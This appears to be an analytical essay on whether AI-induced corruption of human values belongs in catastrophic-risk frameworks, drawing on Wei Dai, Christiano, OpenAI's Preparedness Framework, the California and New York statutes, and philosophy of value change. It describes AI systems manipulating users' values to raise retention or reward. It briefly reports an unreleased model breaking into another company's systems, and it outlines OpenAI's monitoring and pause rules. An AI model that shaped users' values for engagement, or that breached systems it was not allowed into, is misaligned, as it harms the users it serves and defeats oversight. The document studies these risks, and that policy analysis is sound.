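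Trying to find out what people like most carries a less obvious danger. Suppose a system tries a million variations of an evening's entertainment and keeps whichever one its user rates highest. The winner may be something she would still love after long reflection, or it may exploit a quirk in her judgement, as the adjusted picture of the bear did. The system's engineers can't tell which from the rating alone, and the longer the search, the more chances it has to find a quirk. The makers of the companion app ran this kind of search when they kept the variations that held users longest.

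Finally, an AI system could produce moral arguments that are wrong but extremely persuasive, perhaps because a user sincerely asked for help with a moral question. Neither the user nor the system's makers can see the flaw in these arguments, whereas the student in an earlier section changed her mind about her family after weighing good arguments on both sides.

Wei Dai concedes that people would invent new addictions without AI. He is worried because he expects AI to accelerate the technologies that disturb values more than it accelerates understanding of how to handle them. He would worry less if AI turned out to be as useful to moral philosophers as to engineers.

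### Corruption as a weapon

The other neglected problem in the post is deliberate value corruption. In a world with many AI systems that serve different owners, each owner has a reason to use its systems to shift other people's values in its own favour, even if those people lose more than the owner gains. For example, a religious movement might want converts, or a company might want citizens who care less about privacy.

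Wei Dai believes attackers would have an advantage. An attacker can easily measure success by checking whether the target claims to hold the desired values or behaves in ways more useful to the attacker, and AI systems learn well when success is easy to measure. A defender has to tell manipulation from useful information, and nobody knows how to state that difference precisely enough to train a system on it. People could protect themselves by refusing all outside messages, including those from friends who might be repeating what an AI system told them, but they would lose the conversations that help them improve their values.

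He adds that this defence is much easier for some people than for others. A man who is certain that his god's glory is all that matters can tell his AI system to block anything that might change his mind. Someone who has complicated values and suspects that some of them are mistaken needs to keep listening, and so remains open to attack. If the two compete for long enough, certainty will tend to spread whether or not it is justified.

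Google DeepMind's experiments on manipulation give this only limited support, because the participants had no AI system helping them resist. The experiments can't show that manipulation is more effective than defences against it when both sides have good tools, or that either side could change a person's values.

### The argument for catastrophic severity

Wei Dai's posts give reasons for concern without setting out the case for catastrophic severity step by step. A defender could put it like this:

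1. People's values steer all their later choices, including what they ask powerful AI systems to do.
2. AI could damage the values of most people, or of those who control the most capable systems, before anyone knows how to prevent it.
3. Damaged values also damage the judgement that people would need to notice the damage and repair it.
4. The damage will therefore last until people have made choices that nobody can undo.
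5. Those choices could determine the whole future, so the loss could include most of what that future might have been worth.

The claim that values shape all later choices is a little too strong, since competition and habit also shape many, as proponents of the structural view stress. The claim becomes more plausible as AI systems become more capable. Today, people who want something bad often lack the money, skill or help to get it. Obedient and capable machines would remove these obstacles.

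Value corruption differs most clearly from other disasters in that it damages judgement. Flood survivors still want the dikes rebuilt, but people whose values have changed may see nothing to rebuild, like the companion app's contented users. The damage may be only partial, however. A woman who cares less about her friends can still read an old diary, listen to her sister or feel uneasy about a survey of people like her, and enough of her other values may be intact for her to see what has happened. Some people will also have escaped the influence altogether.

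The whole argument depends on whether the damage would last long enough, which is a separate question about reversibility. If people usually recovered their values within a few years, the harm might be serious but would rarely be catastrophic.

### A dystopia that people want

The philosopher Toby Ord provides a category for the outcome in *The Precipice* (2020). He writes that an existential catastrophe destroys humanity's long-term potential by locking it into a bad set of futures. This could happen through extinction, the permanent collapse of civilisation, or an "unrecoverable dystopia", in which civilisation survives in a terrible form with little or no value.

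According to the EA Forum's encyclopedia entry *Dystopia*, Ord divides these dystopias by how many of their inhabitants want them. Nobody wants an undesired dystopia, only some people want an enforced one, such as the regime in George Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four*, and most people want a desired one. Value corruption is one way to reach a desired dystopia, because people might choose each step freely and like the result.

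The category allows a reviewer to record a catastrophe in which nobody dies or complains. To use it, she must accept that a world can be nearly worthless even if most people in it have what they want. Anyone who thinks that a good life consists of satisfied desires will find this hard to accept. Others will think of a population that happily ignores great suffering among those who have no say. Ord (2020), in *The Long Reflection*, an extract from the same book, gives a reason to take this seriously. He sees a clear decline in persecution over the centuries, but writes that even the most progressive countries have "a long way to go", and he counts the treatment of billions of animals in the meat industry among today's injustices. If AI made people stop caring about such questions, the animals would lose a great deal, but people would not miss the moral progress that could have helped them.

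### Sudden and gradual catastrophe

Reviewers often imagine existential catastrophe as a sudden event. In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024), Kasirzadeh calls this the decisive view and quotes Ord, who sees a catastrophe as "a single decisive event" rather than a series of events that are bad only when added together. She contrasts this view with accumulative risk, in which many smaller harms build up until they cross a critical threshold. Researchers usually classify these harms as ethical or social risks rather than existential ones.

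Her distinction helps explain why value change might appear among the milder social harms on a risk map. A reviewer who assesses each harm separately could correctly rate a lonely evening, a biased feed and a bad argument as minor, even if such harms are catastrophic in total. Gradual disempowerment, which the structural view describes, is also a danger of this kind.

Ord's definition fits a desired dystopia awkwardly if people drift into one, because it requires a decisive moment. Perhaps the best candidate is the last day on which enough people still wanted to turn back, which could pass unnoticed. Kasirzadeh's account doesn't require such a moment, but it does require a threshold, and nobody has proposed one for values. Many small changes also don't necessarily add up to a large one. Some AI systems may make their users more generous while others make theirs less so, and a reviewer has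 to show that the changes are mostly in the same direction before calling the total a catastrophe.

*Beyond Existential Risk*, published by the research group Forethought, argues that likely futures include some between extremely good and comparatively worthless. It concludes that people who care about the long term should try to improve the values that humanity may lock in this century, as well as reducing existential risk. On this view, value corruption that reduced the potential value of humanity's future by a third would be among the most important events in history, even though it wouldn't meet Ord's definition. This makes a high severity rating easier to defend, because a reviewer no longer has to believe that almost everything would be lost.

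### Can explicit reasoning catch the errors?

Wei Dai's post drew replies from several people who worked on AI safety. Rohin Shah, who summarised the field's research in his *Alignment Newsletter* and later worked at DeepMind, thought the analogy with machine learning was weaker than it looked. He expected intuitive judgements to go badly wrong in new environments, but noted that people can also reason explicitly and recognise when a situation is beyond them. Explicit reasoning has worked in cities and laboratories, which are very unlike the conditions in which humans evolved, whereas image classifiers can fail on images almost identical to their training data.

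Wei Dai replied that explicit reasoning is often wrong in the short run. It may eventually reach the right answer, given time and friendly people to talk to, but perhaps only for the few who are especially good at it. He agreed that intuition and reasoning can check each other, since people feel confused when the two disagree, but said both can err in the same direction when someone wants to believe something. He suggested that this check might already have failed in the cases of Nazism, conspiracy theories and cults, and he doubted that it would hold against much stronger pressure from AI. Another commenter trusted instinct more than reflection, because a gut feeling that mass killing is wrong can stop a person from carrying it out on the basis of a grand theory of society.

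Evidence from vision research is mixed. Pictures designed to fool several classifiers can also influence what people report seeing when they have very little time to look. Sohl-Dickstein takes such results as a hint that video, sound and text made for one person's brain could control her to an extraordinary degree, and says he "wouldn't stand a chance". Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers are more sceptical in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*. They reanalysed data from a prominent paper on images that look like nonsense to people but that classifiers label confidently, and ran five new experiments. They found that people agreed with the classifiers much less, and less consistently, than earlier work had reported. We can't infer much from either result about whether a similar attack on values would work, because a person who briefly mistakes a picture keeps her values.

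### Can the problem wait, and is it worth the effort?

Shah also suggested that researchers who improve safety step by step, as AI becomes more capable, can leave this problem for later. Wei Dai accepted that as a strategy but wanted them to at least acknowledge that someone would have to solve it. Shah agreed, and guessed that most researchers would say in private that the problem was plausible enough to think about.

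In another discussion with Wei Dai, Christiano expected AI systems to do most of the work on value corruption in the long run, but thought that a lot of damage could happen before they were able to. In the meantime, people could study which pressures corrupt values, build systems that are better at helping users work out what they want, and choose safer default settings for products that might manipulate users. Waiting for AI systems to do this work is therefore reasonable only if the damage before then is small or reversible.

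Christiano's objection was about priorities. He accepted that people behave badly on some inputs, but he estimated that work on how society's values develop was perhaps ten times less cost-effective than work on intent alignment, where he also had more to contribute. The argument for large losses needs many things to be true at once. For example, one generation of change might have to halve the value of the future, and AI would have to speed up drift far more than it speeds up ways to prevent it, which he thought had perhaps a 50% chance. If five such steps each had an even chance and were independent, all five would hold only about 3% of the time. Having several routes to unintended corruption makes the step about AI damaging values more likely, since any one of them would be enough.

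He also thought that people who care about drift already know roughly how to avoid it. They could shield someone's moral development from competition, let her reflect at her own pace in a protected setting, and give her control of her resources when she is ready. He believed the main obstacle in practice is that most people don't care whether their values drift. Wei Dai asked how this was compatible with an expected loss of only about 2%. It is a good question, because a remedy that works only for people who already want it would not have helped the companion app's users.

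Wei Dai considered the existential risk from corrupted values comparable to the risk from badly motivated AI, and put each above 20% if superhuman AI arrived soon. Neither he nor Christiano derived their figures from data, so the figures mainly show how much two careful people can disagree. They nearly agreed, though, on how to divide researchers between the two problems. Wei Dai knew of about 20 full-time researchers on AI motivation and none on value corruption, and said that even a risk ten times smaller would justify two. Christiano was happy with about ten researchers on AI motivation for each one on value corruption. His objection therefore supports ranking value corruption below misaligned AI in a risk taxonomy, but not omitting it.

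### Can a value system be wrong about itself?

Another commenter asked the more basic question of how a person's values could be misaligned with themselves. An image classifier is wrong when it calls a bear a truck because there is a bear to compare with its answer, but a person's values have no such external check unless there is an objective morality. The commenter added that they would be indifferent between two completely alien situations. If an argument then gave them a preference, it would probably have changed their beliefs about the situations rather than their values.

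Wei Dai admitted that he had no definitive answer, but replied that some values still seem less arbitrary than others. A value that someone learned as a child in familiar situations, or that has a deep philosophical justification, is more plausibly hers than one caused by a cosmic ray hitting her brain. Random judgements in alien situations seem to him more like the cosmic ray case, and he would not want a powerful machine to maximise them. He also granted part of the point about beliefs. People may apply their values to a mental model of a situation, and the model may fail before the values do. He suggested that ineffective charities may succeed by fooling the part of the mind that estimates how much good a donation does, in which case the donors' values are fine and better information would help them.

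He gave Christiano a different reason for caution. Mathematicians want their beliefs to be true, not just to change in ways they prefer. If moral questions also have right answers, a society could be mistaken about its values and lose a great deal by acting on them. Nobody knows whether moral questions have right answers, so he thought it unsafe to assume that whatever people come to value is correct by definition. This argument leaves open the possibility of corruption, but a reviewer would still need a standard for recognising which changes in values are illegitimate.

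### What a separate heading would do

Shah questioned whether deliberate corruption needed its own heading. He saw it as one of many harms that could arise when powerful AI systems serve competing owners, as nuclear war could arise between states today, and he preferred to avoid such competition altogether. Wei Dai replied that competing systems might settle other conflicts by cooperating or even merging, but the terms would reflect each side's strength beforehand, and people with complex and uncertain values would start at a disadvantage. His reply shows that value corruption could affect who wins such a contest, but not why a register should list it separately from other weapons. A heading for misuse or conflict would probably be enough. There is a better case for listing unintended corruption by an aligned system separately, because it involves neither an attacker nor a disobedient machine.

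A few informal lists already give AI-induced value corruption its own category. Wei Dai's *Problems I've Tried to Legibilize* (2025) uses human-AI safety as a main heading for existential risks and risks of vast suffering that arise "from the interaction between human nature and AI design". The Alignment Forum, a site for technical discussion of AI safety, has a *Human-AI Safety* page that collects posts on the subject, including one from 2018, but its description of the category is still a stub.

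Wei Dai's more recent argument for naming such problems concerns the people who decide whether to release AI systems. In *Legible vs. Illegible AI Safety Problems*, Dai calls a problem "legible" if company leaders and policymakers can understand it and are therefore unlikely to allow a release while it remains unsolved. They may go ahead despite a problem they don't understand. He therefore thinks that making obscure problems understandable matters more than working on them directly, partly because a solution is unlikely to reach real products while the problem stays obscure. If he is right, a heading could be worth having even for a risk with a fairly low probability. But a policymaker who reads only the words "human-AI safety" will not know what to look for, so the entry would have to describe a failure that she could recognise before a release.

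## The view that it does not belong in catastrophic-risk frameworks

A person can believe that AI corrupts people's values and still want to keep the subject out of catastrophic-risk frameworks. In these frameworks, developers or legislators specify which severe dangers to look for in a new model, and which findings should lead to stronger safeguards, a delayed release or a halt in training. People who hold this view want to reserve the frameworks for harms that a test can detect and a developer can prevent. They would leave slow changes in values to other laws and policies, or to the people whose values are changing.

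### What a threat model requires

METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, wrote an example framework for an imaginary developer, based mainly on the European code of practice (METR, 2025). The developer identifies each risk, analyses it and decides whether to accept it. To analyse a risk, it needs a threat model with an actor or failure, a pathway, a victim and an event. It also needs a threshold at which it has to act.

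Biological weapons fit this format well. In OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's policy for deciding whether a model is too dangerous to release, the actor is a "novice" with basic technical training. The pathway is to conceive the weapon, acquire and grow the material, and release it. The event is an attack, and the victims are the people it kills or injures. A model reaches the "High" threshold if it gives the novice meaningful help, beyond what tools available in 2021 offered, in making a known biological threat. Testers can check this before the company releases the model, for instance by asking it to solve laboratory problems.

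The companion app fits catastrophic-risk frameworks badly. Its effect is slow, so there is no single event. The company will probably replace the underlying model several times in three years, so no one model produces the change, and a test of any of them would come too early to find it.

It is hard to identify a victim or set a threshold because the effect is diffuse. A user who skips a dinner has hardly been harmed, and if she also changed jobs that year, nobody can say how much the app contributed. A developer would have to decide how large a shift counts, and among how many users. Any number would be somewhat arbitrary, unlike the threshold for weapons risk, which is whether a novice can make the weapon.

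OpenAI plans separate safeguards against malicious users and against misaligned models that cause harm on their own. Neither fits the case of a woman who chats with an AI app because she enjoys it. She is not malicious, and the model is doing what she and the company ask of it. Her consent also makes it harder to call her a victim.

A reviewer can get around some of these obstacles by defining the event as a change in survey results and by counting across a whole population to deal with diffusion. Consent is the most serious obstacle because counting cannot establish whether a change that people welcome is a harm.

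### OpenAI's five criteria

OpenAI tracks a risk if it meets five criteria:

- **Plausible:** someone can identify a causal pathway by which frontier AI leads to severe harm.
- **Measurable:** OpenAI can build or adopt tests of capabilities that closely track the potential for that harm.
- **Severe:** the harm could kill or gravely injure thousands of people, or cost the economy hundreds of billions of dollars.
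- **Net new:** nobody could produce the same outcome with the tools of about 2021, at that scale, at that cost or with that kind of actor.
- **Instantaneous or irremediable:** people feel the harm immediately, or it is inevitable because no feasible remedy exists.

OpenAI judged that biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI that speeds up AI research met all five criteria. It dropped persuasion, which it had tracked since its *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023), and gives its reasons in a single paragraph. OpenAI already forbids people to use its products to manipulate political views, investigates influence operations and studies the emotional effects of its models. It believes many problems of AI persuasion need solutions "at a systemic or societal level". It also states that persuasion risks do not fit the criteria, without saying which one they fail.

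Goldman and Kahn (2025) reported the decision in *OpenAI updated its safety framework*, under a headline that OpenAI no longer saw mass manipulation as a critical risk. The claim in the paragraph is narrower, because a risk can be serious and still fail a criterion such as measurability.

In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz looked for OpenAI's unstated reason for excluding persuasion. The only technical ground he could find was the requirement that harm be instantaneous or irremediable, which he traces to Meta. OpenAI acknowledges that Meta's framework influenced its criteria. Mowshowitz accepts that other teams at OpenAI and society should handle milder persuasion risks. But he thinks OpenAI should itself track models persuasive enough to change a whole country, because a preparedness framework is supposed to cover risks long before they become problems.

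Mowshowitz makes a good case about propaganda that could start a war. But the severity criterion is also an obstacle to including gradual value change, because it covers only deaths, grave injuries and financial losses. If a country's citizens stopped caring about cruelty to animals, that change would not count as harm under the criterion.

Removing persuasion probably made little difference to value change anyway. A test of persuasive skill measures whether a model can win people over, and a companion that never argues for anything might do badly on it and still change what its users care about. The public efforts that OpenAI mentions in the same paragraph would not help much with the companion app either. They concern content provenance, meaning records of where a picture or video came from, and the app's users already know where its messages come from.

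OpenAI also left persuasion out of its "Research Categories," which cover capabilities that do not meet the criteria for tracking but could still contribute to severe harm, including some that need more study before anyone can measure them rigorously. Nuclear risks and a model's ability to undermine its own safeguards are both in this group. The difficulty of measuring value change is a good reason not to make it a tracked category, but it does not justify leaving it unresearched.

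Because the last criterion uses "or", a slow harm can satisfy it if no remedy exists. Evidence that changes in values were irreversible would therefore remove one objection to tracking them.

### The rewrite of 2026

In August 2026 OpenAI announced changes to its safety practices, after an unreleased model broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and another, Astra, appeared close to a critical level of skill at cyberattacks. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that the company was rewriting the Preparedness Framework. In its own announcement, *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI promises to "evolve" the framework to bring together monitoring, alignment and security. The announcement doesn't mention persuasion or the five criteria.

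OpenAI apparently had not published its revised Preparedness Framework by early November. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, from September, still applies the existing framework's "Critical" threshold. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which the company published later that month, describes work on a framework for documenting the safety of training runs. The company's *Safety* news page lists no revised Preparedness Framework among its announcements from 7 October to 9 November. So the April 2025 wording seems to stand, and the planned changes mostly concern control over AI systems rather than their effects on users.

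### What the statutes count

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act of 2025 (SB 53) requires large developers to publish how they assess catastrophic risk. The statute defines such a risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage or loss. The harm must arise from a single incident in which the model does at least one of the following: gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; engages in a cyberattack, or in conduct equivalent to murder, assault, extortion or theft, without meaningful human oversight; or evades the control of its developer or user.

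New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, in June 2025 with a somewhat different definition from California's. "Critical harm" meant the death or serious injury of at least 100 people, or at least $1 billion in damage to rights in money or property. The text did not expressly require a single incident, but the harm had to come through a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or through a model that, without meaningful human intervention, did something that would be a serious enough crime if a person did it. The governor signed the act that December after agreeing to amendments that would bring it closer to California's law, so California's definition is the better guide to both states.

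The single-incident condition excludes some harms that are far more concrete than a change in values. According to Digital Trends' *ChatGPT’s yes-man era may finally be coming to an end*, the Wall Street Journal linked at least seven suicides, a murder-suicide and a mass shooting to long conversations with ChatGPT. According to the report, these links do not establish that the chatbot caused the deaths. Even if it had, and there had been sixty cases instead of nine, they would have been separate incidents, in different homes after different conversations. One could argue that releasing the faulty model was the single incident, but that is not the natural reading of the condition.

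OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company published in May 2026 to meet its Californian and European obligations, repeats California's figures, though it mentions only fatalities where the statute also counts serious injuries. It includes harmful manipulation as a systemic risk, which the European code requires. So OpenAI now covers manipulation in the document it wrote for regulators and omits persuasion from the one it wrote for itself. (Google DeepMind chose to add manipulation to its own framework.)

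This inclusion has had little practical effect so far. For cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control, OpenAI estimates the likelihood and severity of harm and sorts models into three tiers. It has set no tiers for manipulation, calls its approach "exploratory" and expects monitoring after release to work better than tests beforehand. Monitoring could suit value change, which nobody can observe before release. But OpenAI defines harmful manipulation as "strategic distortion of human behavior" and gives influence operations and election interference as examples, so a team monitoring for those would have no reason to check whether a companion app's users still cared about their friends.

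### Scoring the companion app

The table applies these definitions to the version of the companion app that nobody uses maliciously. Its ten million users have come to care less about their friendships. The verdicts are illustrative.

| Test | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: plausible | Doubtful | The app could plausibly weaken friendships, but a path from there to thousands of deaths is speculative |
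| OpenAI: measurable | Fails | No test of a model's capabilities predicts what its users will value in three years |
| OpenAI: severe | Fails on present evidence | Caring less about friends is neither an injury nor an economic loss |
| OpenAI: net new | Doubtful | Companion apps existed in 2021, though they were less capable |
| OpenAI: instantaneous or irremediable | Unknown | The harm is slow, and nobody knows whether it can be undone |
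| California: over 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage | Fails | The app's main effect is on priorities |
| California: a single incident | Fails | The change takes several hundred evenings |
| California: a weapon, a listed crime or cyberattack without oversight, or loss of control | Fails | The app only holds conversations |
| New York, as passed in June 2025: at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage | Fails | The app's main effect is on priorities |
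| New York, as passed in June 2025: a weapon or an unsupervised crime | Fails | Keeping someone company is legal |

The app could come closer to OpenAI's definition of severe harm than this suggests. If, to use an invented rate, losing touch with friends caused one extra death a year for every 10,000 users, there would be 1,000 extra deaths a year among ten million users, or 3,000 in three years. OpenAI doesn't require severe harm to happen in one incident, so the total might count as thousands of deaths. California's statute would still exclude the app, because each death would be a separate incident. Even a reviewer who included the app on this basis would be counting deaths from isolation, and users whose values had changed but who were healthy and contented would still not count.

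These definitions exclude other harms besides value corruption. If a company used a deceptive chatbot to swing a national election, neither statute would cover this unless people were hurt or someone lost a great deal of money.

### The case for leaving it out

One reason to exclude value corruption is that few people are available to respond when a model becomes dangerous. Under the monitoring rules that OpenAI announced in August 2026, an automated system tries to raise an alert within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity. If it identifies a likely violation of a critical security boundary, staff have another 30 minutes to show that the alarm is false. If they can't, they are expected to pause the activity. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing cost of the work it covers. A change in values that takes three years does not require such a fast response.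 The company could hire other people to study values, but the same senior group would have to review their findings, which would leave that group less time for attacks in progress.

A company might also not obey the threshold. If a model reaches the "Critical" level, the Preparedness Framework can require OpenAI to halt development until it has specified adequate safeguards. A company will halt development only if it is hard to dispute that the model has reached that level. If the threshold were that a tenth of users rank friendship lower, the product team could dispute the wording of the survey, the choice of comparison group and whether the app caused the change. The company might then never act on the threshold. Worse, its staff might learn to treat the thresholds for weapons as negotiable too.

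The danger of letting companies or governments police values is probably the best reason to leave value corruption out of catastrophic-risk frameworks. To find out whether its users' values were deteriorating, a company would have to ask what they thought about God, family and politics, keep the answers and decide which changes were bad. A government could demand those records, or classify support for the opposition as corruption. Well-meaning reviewers would also make mistakes. In 1950, panels of respected citizens in many countries would have recorded growing tolerance of homosexuality as moral decline.

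A company that tunes its app for retention already influences its users' values without being accountable to anyone, as critics can point out. But this mostly supports controls on how companies design and sell products. A consumer regulator would not need to collect anyone's opinions on friendship to ban messages that make users feel guilty for leaving.

Exclusion is therefore easiest to defend as a division of labour, which works only if other safeguards address value corruption. OpenAI says its other safety measures cover many harms below its definition of severe. One of these measures is the Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave. According to CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines*, the October 2026 revision makes human agency one of five core values and wants models to help users pursue their own goals. OpenAI admits that its current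 models do not fully follow the revised spec. The revision would also do little to protect the companion app's contented user, because spending her evenings with the app is now one of her own goals.

### Lead, tobacco and population exposure

Public health agencies routinely deal with harms that are slow and diffuse, and that people sometimes choose. They measure these harms by adding up small effects across everyone exposed.

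Lead in petrol is a good example. A child who grew up beside a busy road in the 1970s might have lost a few points of IQ, but no doctor could have shown that the child would otherwise have scored higher. The loss is easier to see across a population. If IQ scores follow a bell curve with an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 15, about 2.3% of people score below 70. If the average falls by three points, the share rises to about 3.6%. That adds about 130,000 people below 70 in a population of ten million, even though most people would not notice a three-point difference in themselves. The United States phased out leaded petrol, and average blood lead there fell by more than three-quarters between the late 1970s and about 1990.

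The epidemiologist Geoffrey Rose observed that a measure that greatly benefits a population may offer little to each person in it, which he called the prevention paradox. The choir that closed because five singers each lost a little interest is a small example.

Tobacco shows how an agency can deal with consent. Suppose a fifth of adults smoke, and smokers are 20 times as likely as other people to develop lung cancer. Then 100 adults carry as much risk as 480 non-smokers. If none of them smoked, they would carry the risk of 100, so smoking accounts for 380 of the 480, or 79% of cases. The calculation doesn't identify which patients would have stayed well, and it includes smokers who knew the danger. Many governments still let adults buy cigarettes, but tax them, require warnings and restrict advertising. Consent affected which remedies these governments chose, but they still counted the deaths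 of willing smokers.

These cases refute the claim that nobody can assess a harm without an event, a villain or an identifiable victim. They also show how much the statutes' definition of catastrophe depends on suddenness. The World Health Organization estimates that tobacco kills more than seven million people a year, but almost no two of those deaths result from the same incident.

Environmental and health agencies control lead and tobacco under separate laws, with staff who study long-term exposure, while other people prepare for explosions and epidemics. The comparison with lead and tobacco therefore does not show that slow harms belong in catastrophic-risk frameworks. Someone who favours exclusion can accept the comparison and conclude that value change needs a similar agency.

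The comparison with lead is also weaker on measurement. A blood test shows how much lead a child has absorbed, but hours spent on a companion app reveal little about how it affects the user. An app might also make some users more considerate and others less so, and the average could hide both effects. Lead doesn't pose this problem because it never improves children's intelligence. Any register of changes in values would need better indicators than hours of use.

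Consent is a harder problem for AI-induced value corruption than it was for tobacco. Many smokers want to quit, so a government that taxes cigarettes can claim to be helping them do what they already want. A user who is content with her changed values has no wish to go back to her old priorities. Lead did not stop parents from wanting healthy children, but value corruption could affect the voters who decide whether to limit it.

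The largest difference is that people agree lung cancer and brain damage are bad. Toxicologists can argue over how much lead is dangerous without arguing over whether intelligence is worth having. An agency for values would have no such agreement. If its survey showed that loyalty to family had declined by a tenth, its own staff might disagree about whether this was corruption or freedom.

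## Whether corruption can be told apart from ordinary moral change

A category in a taxonomy needs a membership test so that two reviewers will classify the same case the same way. People's values have always changed, often for the better, as when opposition to slavery spread, and a test for value corruption has to exclude such changes. But people with different ethical outlooks often disagree about whether a change is corruption or improvement, and those who see it as improvement will reject a test that classifies it as corruption.

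People disagree about where this risk belongs partly because they use different tests for corruption. Those who classify value change under dependence or manipulation look at how the change came about, while those who fear a dystopia that its inhabitants enjoy have to look at what the inhabitants ended up valuing.

### Legitimate and illegitimate change

In a series of forum posts on the "Value Change Problem", Ammann (2023) looks for a test that avoids ranking values. *1. Premise one* starts by arguing that values are malleable. A person can replace a value, add one, or refine one, as when a woman who took honesty to mean not saying false things decides that it also rules out misleading people with true ones. Nobody is born with a view on everything they will meet, so people have to form new values.

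One objection is that a person's deeper values stay fixed and only their means of pursuing them change. Someone who loses interest in a yellow box after learning that it no longer contains chocolates has not changed their values in any serious sense. Ammann accepts this about the box, but replies that we can always invent a deeper value to explain away a change, and that a theory that can account for every change this way has no explanatory value. The objection matters less for a taxonomy than it seems to, because the companion app's user has still stopped caring about her friends, even if she has wanted only happiness all along.

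Ammann next claims that some value changes are legitimate and others are not, and she illustrates this with people who come to love jazz. Daniel suspects that he is missing something, so he goes to concerts and listens closely for weeks until he comes to love the music. Elsa joins a cult that venerates jazz and uses drugs and psychological pressure to make its members love it. Since both end up with the same value, whatever is wrong in Elsa's case must lie in how she acquired it. Ammann argues that a change is illegitimate to the extent that something impedes a person's self-determination, meaning their ability to direct the change and to slow, stop or redirect it once it is under way. She borrows the word "legitimacy" from political philosophy, where it concerns the procedures behind an institution's power.

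A third listener, Finley, is more like the companion app's user. A recommendation system shows Finley many videos about the joys of jazz, and within weeks Finley is obsessed. Finley had not been curious about jazz before, and the company wanted viewing time, but nobody stopped Finley from closing the app. Ammann judges this case neither clearly legitimate nor clearly illegitimate.

Ammann presents the standard as a starting point and wants to test it on parenting and education, which seem to be hard cases for it. A four-year-old who learns to share did not choose the lesson and can't stop it, yet hardly anyone thinks the child has been wronged. Ammann also accepts that her standard would forbid some welcome changes, such as pressing a button that made everyone in the world peaceful without giving them a say. She accepts this because she expects much worse if people give up on legitimacy.

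In *Value Malleability and its implication for AI alignment*, an abstract for a workshop at the machine learning conference NeurIPS, she also claims that AI systems are increasingly able to affect how people's values change. She concludes that the designers of these systems must neither cause illegitimate change nor prevent legitimate change.

### Causing change and preventing it

In *4. Risks from causing illegitimate value change (performative predictors)*, Ammann explains how a system could break the first duty without anyone intending it, by making people's preferences easier to predict. For example, an AI assistant might gradually narrow a man's tastes until he always asks for a burger and fries. Gabriel and colleagues worried instead about systems that make preferences easier to satisfy.

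In a comment under the post, a researcher who studies preference change disputes part of this, arguing that systems do not always gain from predictable users. Clickbait, for example, makes a click more likely now but may make later behaviour harder to predict. The commenter also separates accidental side effects from influence that a system's training rewards, and worries more about the rewarded influence. Even a benevolent company would face this problem because nobody knows how to specify which changes are legitimate, so engineers need a test for what counts as corruption as much as reviewers do.

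For the second duty, Ammann draws on *Value Capture*, in which the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen describes people whose values are rich and subtle until they meet a simplified version, usually a number, and adopt it unchanged. Two friends on a European holiday skip the opera and cancel dinners because they have not reached their daily step counts. Applicants to American law schools once had to ask themselves what they wanted from a legal career. After a magazine began to rank the schools, most applicants simply aimed for the highest rank, according to the sociologists Nguyen cites.

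*Value Collapse*, the Royal Institute of Philosophy's summary of a lecture by Nguyen, explains that very clear values can lead to value collapse by narrowing people's attention, so they stop looking at things that might have taught them what else matters. Ammann expects AI to make this worse. A program that screens job applicants by a firm's existing criteria will efficiently discard the unusual candidate who might have shown a human reader that the criteria were too narrow. An assistant that suggests hobbies based on what a man already likes may keep him from finding out that he could have liked something else.

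Nguyen's work poses a problem for a test based on self-determination, because value capture is often voluntary. People buy step counters, for example, because they know the numbers will motivate them. Nguyen also accepts values that come from outside, since most of our values began with parents, teachers and friends. He objects when a person stops adjusting those values to her own experience.

White (2024), in *Automated Influence and Value Collapse*, goes further and rejects the common argument that apps harm people by taking control of their attention. He points out that 44% of viewers clicked on the first banner advertisements in 1994, while fewer than 1% click on banners now. On his account, users can still look elsewhere but have less and less motivation to do so. He cites an experiment in which participants learned to associate a colour with money, and the colour later slowed them down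 when they were searching for something else. White admits that this task is very different from using social media and that a reward is not quite a value. The advertising figures are even weaker support, because people who ignore banners may still seek out an AI companion every night.

If White is right, though, a person can lose the inclination to correct her course while keeping the ability. The companion app's user, for example, is still free to call a friend. A test of ability alone would miss the problem, so the test should also cover whether she still comes across things that might change her mind.

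### When an action changes the standard

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) describes the same difficulty mathematically. Engineers commonly describe a decision-making system with a Markov decision process, which consists of the possible states of the world, the available actions, the probability that each action leads from one state to another, and a reward function that scores each step. The engineer looks for the policy, or rule for choosing actions, with the highest expected total score. In this model the reward function never changes.

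Carroll and colleagues let a person's reward function change. They add a set of "cognitive states", written θ, which cover whatever affects a person's evaluations, including beliefs, moods and values. Each θ has its own reward function, *R*<sub>θ</sub>, and an action can alter θ along with the rest of the world. The same step may then have different scores under different reward functions, and the model leaves open which should count. They call a situation normatively ambiguous if no policy is best by every reward function the person could come to have.

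Suppose that each month the companion app can either leave a user's friendships alone or draw her away from them, and that her values change permanently at the end of the first month of influence. A month without influence scores 10 by her original values. A month of influence scores 4 by those values and 15 by the values it produces. The table shows the total scores over three months.

| Values used for scoring | Left alone | Influenced | Better option |
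|---|---|---|---|
| Initial: those she starts with | 10 + 10 + 10 = 30 | 4 + 4 + 4 = 12 | Leave her alone |
| Final: those she ends with | 10 + 10 + 10 = 30 | 15 + 15 + 15 = 45 | Influence her |
| Moment by moment: those she holds during each month | 10 + 10 + 10 = 30 | 4 + 15 + 15 = 34 | Influence her |

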